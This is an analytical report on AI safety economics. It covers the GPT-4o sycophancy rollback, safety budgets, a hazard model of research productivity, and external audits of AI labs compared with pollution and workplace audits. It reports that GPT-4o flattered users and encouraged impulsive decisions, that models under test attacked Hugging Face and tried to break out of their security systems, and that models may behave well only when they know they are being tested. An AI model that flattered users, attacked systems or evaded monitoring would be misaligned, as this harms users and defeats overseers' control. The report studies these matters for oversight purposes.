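OpenAI's worst known reversal came after a small trial had gone well. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

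OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated tests before launch, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease and launched the update. Two months earlier, Amodei had acted on his staff's warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the danger had turned out to be smaller than they feared.

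A larger trial would not have helped OpenAI detect the flattery, because people often like being flattered. Ten times as many users would probably have given ten times as many favourable ratings, and the rule of three doesn't help when a developer records failures as successes. OpenAI had even used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it thinks helped to cause the problem.

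OpenAI did not say how much the reversal cost. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the company spent several days of staff time on the repair and faced public criticism, including from former executives. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people may have talked to the faulty version. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

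The company then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when a model's metrics were good. Another week of testing in April might have been worthwhile, but only if someone had known to check for flattery.

### Do slower releases cost growth?

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC on 15 September 2026 that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine the company's business or revenue growth, Hürriyet Daily News reported. She said that even if development stopped now, the world would already have a "massive" amount of intelligence to draw on. Her argument seems to be that customers have not yet made full use of existing models, so a developer can keep growing for a while without new ones.

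Friar was making a forecast, and a finance chief talking to nervous investors is unlikely to tell them that caution will hurt sales. Industry leaders had just called for slower development, and OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion. 财联社's *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire report, adds that shares of related companies had fallen and that Friar stressed how much cash OpenAI had.

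OpenAI's later sales are a rough test of her claim. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was $50 billion. Hindustan Times reports that this was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

These figures partly support Friar, because they show that releasing another model does not guarantee growth. But sales surged after the release of a model that customers liked, then stalled weeks later when a new one disappointed them. If existing models were enough to keep revenue growing, sales should not have stalled.

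OpenAI was also holding back a next-generation model for more safety work, as Friar confirmed in an October interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*. If that model would have sold better than GPT-6.2, the delay may explain part of the shortfall. To measure the cost of the delay, OpenAI would need to know how much customers would have spent on the unreleased model.

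### Harm before the first customer

A slow rollout protects people from misuse of a model, and from the model itself once it is in use, but several incidents in 2026 began earlier, in training or testing. The clearest case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which AI models planned and carried out while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

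A longer trial with selected customers would have made no difference, because no customer took part in the attack. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for the public at the time would have stopped the attack. If so, its safeguards were weaker for its own experiments than for customers' use of the models.

It has since built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks can try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if there were 100 runs, for instance, the rule of three again means that Astra's clean record would still be compatible with a rate of about 3%.

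OpenAI drew the same lesson when it paused some training in August. As models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow", it wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Delaying a release may even increase those risks if staff use the unreleased model more in the meantime. To reduce them, a developer has to pay for isolated test systems and constant monitoring of its models before it can sell them.

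## Safety budgets: what is spent and what the spending produces

Developers pay for isolated test systems and constant monitoring out of their safety budgets, and outsiders know little about the size of those budgets. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Amodei wrote that month that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, a phrase that could mean 5% or 40%.

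### What counts as safety spending

A developer can measure its safety effort in staff, computing power or money, and the results can differ widely. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom work on safety and use 5% of the research chips. If each researcher costs $1 million a year and the chips cost $9 billion, the company could truthfully say that it spends 20% of its research payroll on safety, 5% of its research computing, or 6.5% of the two combined.

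A lot of work also serves both safety and sales. A model that reliably follows instructions causes fewer accidents and is easier to sell. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its training data and training environments to make its models better aligned (more likely to act as people intend), and some of that work could also make them better products. If one developer counts such work as safety and another doesn't, they can report very different safety budgets for the same activity.

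Whether caution is an investment depends more on who benefits from the work than on what the work is called. The table ranks the work roughly by how much it returns to the developer, highest first.

| Spending | What the developer gets | What others get |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Protection for its most valuable asset | Fewer criminals with an unrestricted model |
| Making models follow instructions | A product that customers prefer | Fewer accidents |
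| Monitoring its own AI agents | Fewer incidents and interruptions | Fewer attacks like the one on Hugging Face |
| Blocking dangerous uses | Less legal risk, but some lost sales | Most of the benefit, since the victims are rarely customers |
| Publishing research on controlling future models | Reputation, recruits and early expertise | Nearly all of the benefit, including what rivals learn |

A company that cared only about profit would spend generously on the first rows and very little on the last, research on the worst risks. Its total safety budget could therefore grow quickly with little of the increase going to that research. Good returns on security wouldn't show that research on the worst risks pays for itself.

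### Proposed and disclosed shares

In 2024 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with many co-authors, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethics. In 2023 OpenAI had pledged that, over four years, it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by July of that year to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. According to press reports in 2024, the team never received that much.

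Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to shipping new products. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, after OpenAI had paid for years of his work. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who had also spent years at OpenAI and had led its research on how models should respond to users in distress, later joined him there.

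The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, the promised share would have fallen from 20% to 1.25% after four years, even if the company had kept the pledge.

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research computing went to safety, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, the share was about 6% in a sample week in July, and 12% for research that AI itself carried out. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the figures tend to understate safety's share.

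The 12% figure for safety is less certain than the 6%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also gives a range of 6% to 12%, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of research computing used for AI-driven research of every kind. Both figures are one company's estimates for a single week.

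Six per cent is less than a fifth of what Bengio and his co-authors asked for, though they meant a share of whole research budgets, including salaries. A proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, goes much further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the proposal's example, in which developers would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety would therefore take at least five-sixths of research computing. Such a rule would work mainly by slowing development, and its effect on developers racing one another would depend on how they responded.

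A more modest increase might be cheap. If half of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for January to June 2026 went to research, and safety received 6% of that, safety's share would be about $270 million, or 1.6% of the company's revenue in those six months. Doubling it would cost another $270 million in chips, plus whatever the displaced capability research would have earned. Those lost earnings could easily exceed the cost of the chips.

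### The staff moves of 2026

Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers in August 2026, and in November it was also moving model-building staff to safety work. Nolan reports that the dozens of model builders who had already moved will stay on safety work indefinitely, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following them. In an essay quoted by Scripps News, Amodei acknowledged that holding back models had led to "costly delays".

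Together the moves involve more than 250 people. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025. The moves involve over a tenth of that number, but a smaller share of the current staff if the company has kept growing.

Headcount is a poor measure of what safety work produces. A product engineer who moves to a safety team may need months to learn the field, and the experienced researchers who teach newcomers do less research in the meantime. And if a hundred people move to safety teams that get no more computing power, they may be able to run few experiments.

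AI agents make headcount an even weaker measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An experienced person who can tell whether an agent's work is right may therefore be worth far more to a safety team than their share of the hours implies.

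Counting the work done is better than counting staff, but it also has problems. Anthropic screens every action that agents take on its main internal platform. Soni reports that in August the screening made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, which comes to more than 21,000. The total doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous actions got through.

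Repeating the same test before and after the spending would give better evidence. For security, a developer could hire the same outside team each year to try to break in and record how long it takes. OpenAI's test of whether models attack the surrounding security systems is a step toward this, because the company can run it on each new model.

### How much risk a month of research removes

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what would follow if it reduced the risk by a lot or a little. In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, roughly the chance that it happens in a given short period, is

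(h + k × v) × e⁻ˢ

Here h is the danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each unit of progress towards a stronger one, and v is the speed of that progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to S halves the danger from the current model and from all later ones.

A regulator in the model wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

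Gan's calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project expects full-speed development to take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. It guesses that a system of outside risk assessment would cut that chance to about 40%. Gan treats the system as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that much. At this "fitted" productivity, a month of research using 5% of the developer's computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger.

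Gan's first bound is the research productivity below which no plan can keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, the danger just from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. With every chip working on safety at the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's allowed delay, so the bound is 17.2/30, or 0.57 times the fitted productivity.

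That test is generous, because it leaves no chips for building the final model. The second bound, 0.69, comes from a plan that would work, in which the developer does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after that year the developer can repeat its original capability research with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%. It puts the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

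The plan leaves customers with no service for 30 months. They lose only 13% of the services' value over five years, because the most valuable services come later, but it is hard to see how a company with Anthropic's computing commitments would survive until then. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a much milder plan would be enough. The developer would work only on safety for seven and a half months, then give customers about 39% of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the value in the first two years. Better evidence about productivity would therefore be very valuable, even if the research that produced it made no model safer.

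In Gan's model, a larger safety budget is a poor substitute for more time. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff learn by studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about 21%. Devoting all computing power to safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning less than three times as fast.

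The fitted figure can also be tried on the earlier invented example, in which a $3 billion delay had to cut a 10% chance of an incident by 5 percentage points. Six weeks of research at the usual share would cut it by about 1 point, and six weeks with every chip on safety by less than 3. At 1 point per model, the knowledge would have to protect about five such models before the delay paid for itself. (Gan's figure is about losing control of AI, so for other incidents this is only an indication of scale.)

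Whether learning first works therefore depends heavily on whether safety knowledge lasts. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance during the period, Gan's approach of spending a year learning first works only if research productivity is higher than the fitted value.

Many people would reject Gan's starting figure of 75%. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers that put the median chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. A lower figure leaves the two bounds unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The model also assumes that developers obey the rules and that regulators can measure the hazard, which nobody can do today.

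### If the problems are not yet solvable

A larger safety budget may not improve safety much if researchers don't know how to make more powerful AI safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he sees no good argument for Amodei's belief that careful operation and moderate caution can keep the risks acceptable as AI grows more powerful.

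Spending more on testing may also just produce more reassuring results if a model behaves well only when tested. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a model's potential to know that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety.

Slowing down could do harm if safety research produces nothing. In Gan's model, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous AI model and gets no extra protection.

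Much safety work needs no breakthrough, because engineers already know how to repair a security hole or restrict access to a computing cluster. This helps answer the objection for spending that mostly benefits the developer, but not for research on controlling future models.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time and that automated alignment research, in which AI does some of the work, helps a lot. Amodei similarly says that investing in risk prevention won't suffice unless capabilities advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. If AI can do the research, safety work may soon become much more productive, and a developer can expand it by using more chips without first finding scarce experts.

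But the same AI also speeds up capability research, which used most of the research computing power in Anthropic's sample week. People have to check what the automated researchers produce, and Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention was already scarce. An unnoticed mistake in safety research could make a developer more confident in a model that is no safer.

In Gan's model, spending safety money immediately gets most of the benefit of saving it for better research tools, even under assumptions that favour waiting. Those assumptions are that research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and that half of what researchers learn at the start fades. The best time to begin a year-long safety pause is then just after the ninth month, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. A pause that begins immediately cuts it by 44.8 points.

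## External audits: when outside checking is worth its cost

Most of the evidence that safety spending works comes from developers themselves. Anthropic counted its own repaired security holes, and OpenAI ran its own test of whether models attack the systems around them. An outside audit could give customers and regulators a reason to believe such claims, but many outside checks are too weak to do that.

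### What makes a check an audit

An audit needs a standard to check against, access to the evidence, independence from the company, and a consequence if the company fails the audit. An accountant auditing a company applies published accounting rules, can inspect its ledgers, and is not allowed to own shares in it. If the accountant refuses to sign, lenders and shareholders lose confidence in the company.

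Even a good test usually lacks some of these features when a developer commissions it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, researchers from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They saw internal code, spoke to some technical staff and found several new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults in its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The exercise probably made OpenAI safer, but a customer could conclude very little from it.

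A certificate of process shows only that a company follows its written procedures, for instance that a manager signs a risk assessment before every release. A company can earn one even if its risk assessments are worthless.

### What each level of audit could detect

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much to trust an audit. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which led the paper. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing. The costs below are the paper's estimates, which it gives "with very high uncertainty".

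| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; outside testing of several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Undisclosed models; staff ignoring written policy; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; some access to model internals, company records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
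| 3. High | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

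At the first level, auditors largely take the company's word. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its decision records and check that the model they examined is the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought only the first was achievable, and they expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. If people invested in the methods soon, they thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth, which is strict enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China, in late 2027.

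Higher audit levels cover the whole company because its most dangerous system may not be the one it sells. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so an auditor who examined only ChatGPT could have correctly given it a good report and still missed the danger.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor who checks only a developer's well-guarded public service might conclude that the model is secure, even though a thief could copy carelessly stored weights and use the model without that service. An audit can also go out of date within days if engineers relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool.

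### How an audit can pay for itself

An audit can save a developer money by finding faults before they cause an expensive incident. A $5 million fee is small for a frontier developer, equal to about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier invented example, where an incident would cost the developer $60 billion, a $5 million audit would break even if it cut the probability of the incident by about 0.008 percentage points.

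Delay costs far more than the fee. If the audit holds up a release for a week and the developer loses $500 million in profit, the audit has to cut the probability by about 0.8 percentage points to be worth it, roughly a hundred times the cut needed to cover the fee alone. Auditors who work alongside the developer's own testers are therefore much better value than auditors who start when the model is finished.

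Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems before release, and that developers then addressed them. A developer benefits from such an audit even if nobody else hears about it.

An audit can also earn a developer money by making a true claim believable. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and a hospital group would pay $10 million a year extra for a supplier it knew to be careful. Since it can't tell them apart, it will pay any developer about $5 million extra. If a strict auditor passes 90% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones, nine out of ten developers that pass are careful. The hospital group will then pay $9 million extra for a developer that passes, so a careful developer that passes gains $4 million a year.

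A lenient auditor passes every careful developer and 80% of the careless ones. Only 56% of the developers that pass are careful, so a pass adds just $0.6 million to what the hospital group would have paid anyway. Lenders and insurers would learn equally little from a pass.

A careless developer that chooses its own auditor will choose a lenient one, and auditors that give failing results will lose business. If customers understand this, they will discount every pass, including those that careful developers earned. If they don't, they will pay $9 million for a certificate worth $5.6 million, and careless developers will collect the difference. A careful developer can try to avoid this problem by hiring a strict auditor, but this works only if customers know which auditors are strict.

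### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

To guard against corruption, the rules let the regulator strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

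Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and for two years placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
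- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, in unannounced visits soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

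The researchers also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the researchers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

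The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and most came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also raise the estimated effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations.

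Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect.

The experiment suggests that audits can reduce harm, but offers much less evidence that they are profitable for the plants being audited. Honest audits forced the worst plants to clean up or risk a penalty, while the benefit went to people who lived near the plants or downstream. When plants could choose their audits, many bought cheap, inaccurate ones.

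### Workplace inspections in California

An experiment on workplace safety in California turned out better for the companies. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They tracked injuries and business results in both groups over time, so a general improvement in safety would not have been mistaken for an effect of the inspections.

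The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, the insurance costs of paying injured employees. Levine (2012) told a US congressional committee that the team found no reduction in sales or credit ratings, no discernible harm to companies' survival, and no effect on employment or wages. He also said inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

A study of 818 workplaces could miss a small effect on sales or jobs, so finding none doesn't prove there was none. But the inspections clearly weren't ruinous, and employers received part of the savings from lower compensation costs because they already paid for injuries through their insurance. Gujarat's plants didn't have to pay for the illness their pollution caused.

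The inspectors worked for the government, and the workplaces neither chose nor paid them. The experiment therefore tested outside checking without the conflict of interest that arises when companies hire their own auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives carries over best to AI. Gujarat's pollution auditors were qualified and could lose their licences, yet many reported what their clients wanted until someone else assigned them, paid them and rechecked their work. AI auditors may be more idealistic, but a developer that chooses its own auditors puts them under the same pressure.

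AI audits are harder to recheck. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument ten days later. A second team of AI auditors could also repeat a test of whether a filter blocks requests for hacking help, provided the developer kept the same version of the model. But no instrument measures the chance of losing control of AI, so auditors of the worst risks have to judge arguments instead.

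METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had few respondents and because of the way its questions were framed. Two groups of experts could read the same survey and reasonably go on disagreeing, whereas a pollution auditor can settle a disagreement by taking another sample.

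The review shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer in public and keep working with it. This may be partly because METR accepts no payment for this work, as it states on its *Featured Research* page. But METR could do little without the access and free use of models that developers give it.

The experiments also relied on large samples. Duflo and colleagues studied hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few organisations able to audit them. If one evaluator specialises in biological weapons and another in how models behave during training, assigning them at random makes little sense. An outside body could still choose the evaluators, and a common fund could pay them.

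The benefits are also harder to measure, because researchers can't count rare catastrophes as they counted injuries and pollution readings.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator had the power to penalize plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study. A truthful report has much less effect when nobody has to act on it.

### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

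Anthropic has gone furthest in embedding outside evaluators. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

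This access produced a finding within weeks. The Associated Press reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. That worried people who think AI is developing too quickly, though shareholders may well have welcomed it.

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators fewer rights than it gives METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

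Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture looks more like Gujarat's old rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it. Faculty's staff may be honest, but an outsider has no good way to tell whether the business relationship influenced a favourable report.

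OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

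The access is narrower than Altman promised. Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

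Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say over much of the investigation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. To publish an OpenAI employee's statement, Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms are better for the public than those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions at all.

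Both companies' arrangements are similar in length to audits at the second level of assurance. But that level also requires interviews across several departments and enough records to check the company's account, so restricting interviews to approved staff is a serious limitation. Neither arrangement comes close to the third level, at which auditors may examine anything they like and someone other than the developer pays.

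### Which commitments are binding

Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and appoint an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess whether these controls operate as intended (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

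The accord sets up a weak audit regime. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies promised only to meet and develop standards. For now, an auditor would check whether a company's own controls work as the company intended, so controls could pass even if they were too weak for the danger. The board committee can demand repairs, but the accord created no regulator to step in if it doesn't. The signatories acknowledged that turning these steps into law might make sense later.

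The accord still had some effect. OpenAI said its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, so at least one signatory has acted on the audit clause. Signatories would also find it more embarrassing to back out because they made the promise publicly.

All 12 safety policies in METR's comparison include some form of internal or external oversight. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text METR quotes. A company that firmly promises outside assessment in its framework is therefore legally required to keep that promise. But companies write their own frameworks, and can make the promise easier to keep by wording it vaguely.

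Two other California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, while SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits. That protection would encourage careful developers to seek certification, but careless ones would have more reason to look for a lenient certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely.

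Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run the mandatory tests he called for in November 2026. The government could then revoke a lenient auditor's licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Gujarat's auditors also needed licences, but most of the improvement there came only after someone started checking their work and changed who paid them.

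### Secrets, scarce auditors and false reassurance

Giving auditors more access can help them detect more, but it can also lead to more leaks. Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals, especially since the same few organisations work for several companies. During the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the visiting researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Companies in merger talks protect secrets similarly, by letting a small separate team study sensitive documents in an isolated system.

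These precautions don't resolve every dispute, because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a model's architecture may help explain why it behaves badly, but Anthropic withholds it even from METR.

Auditors are also scarce. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which one of the researchers said were often wrong or overconfident. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Krell's company sells security services, but his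 objection is hard to dismiss because human attention is already scarce inside Anthropic.

Even if developers can afford to hire more auditors, doing so would take people away from other safety work. Many of the people who could check the controls on current models are safety researchers, and they would have to stop looking for ways to control future models.

False reassurance may be the biggest drawback of external audits. In the hospital example, a customer who mistakes a lenient auditor for a strict one believes the developer is 90% likely to be careful when the true figure is 56%. The customer might then let the model act without human supervision. A board could make the same mistake and approve a release its own staff had doubts about. In either case, the developer has paid for an audit that increased the risk.

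Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit should list the assumptions behind its conclusions and expire when one of those assumptions stops being true. That would make false reassurance less likely, but a developer would have to pay for a new audit whenever it changed its model or safeguards significantly. A company that releases new models every few months would need auditors almost continuously.

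## Whether customers, insurers and courts reward the careful developer

A developer recovers what it spends on caution only if someone outside the company makes caution profitable. Customers could pay more for a safer model, insurers could charge careful developers less, and courts could make careless developers pay for the harm they cause.

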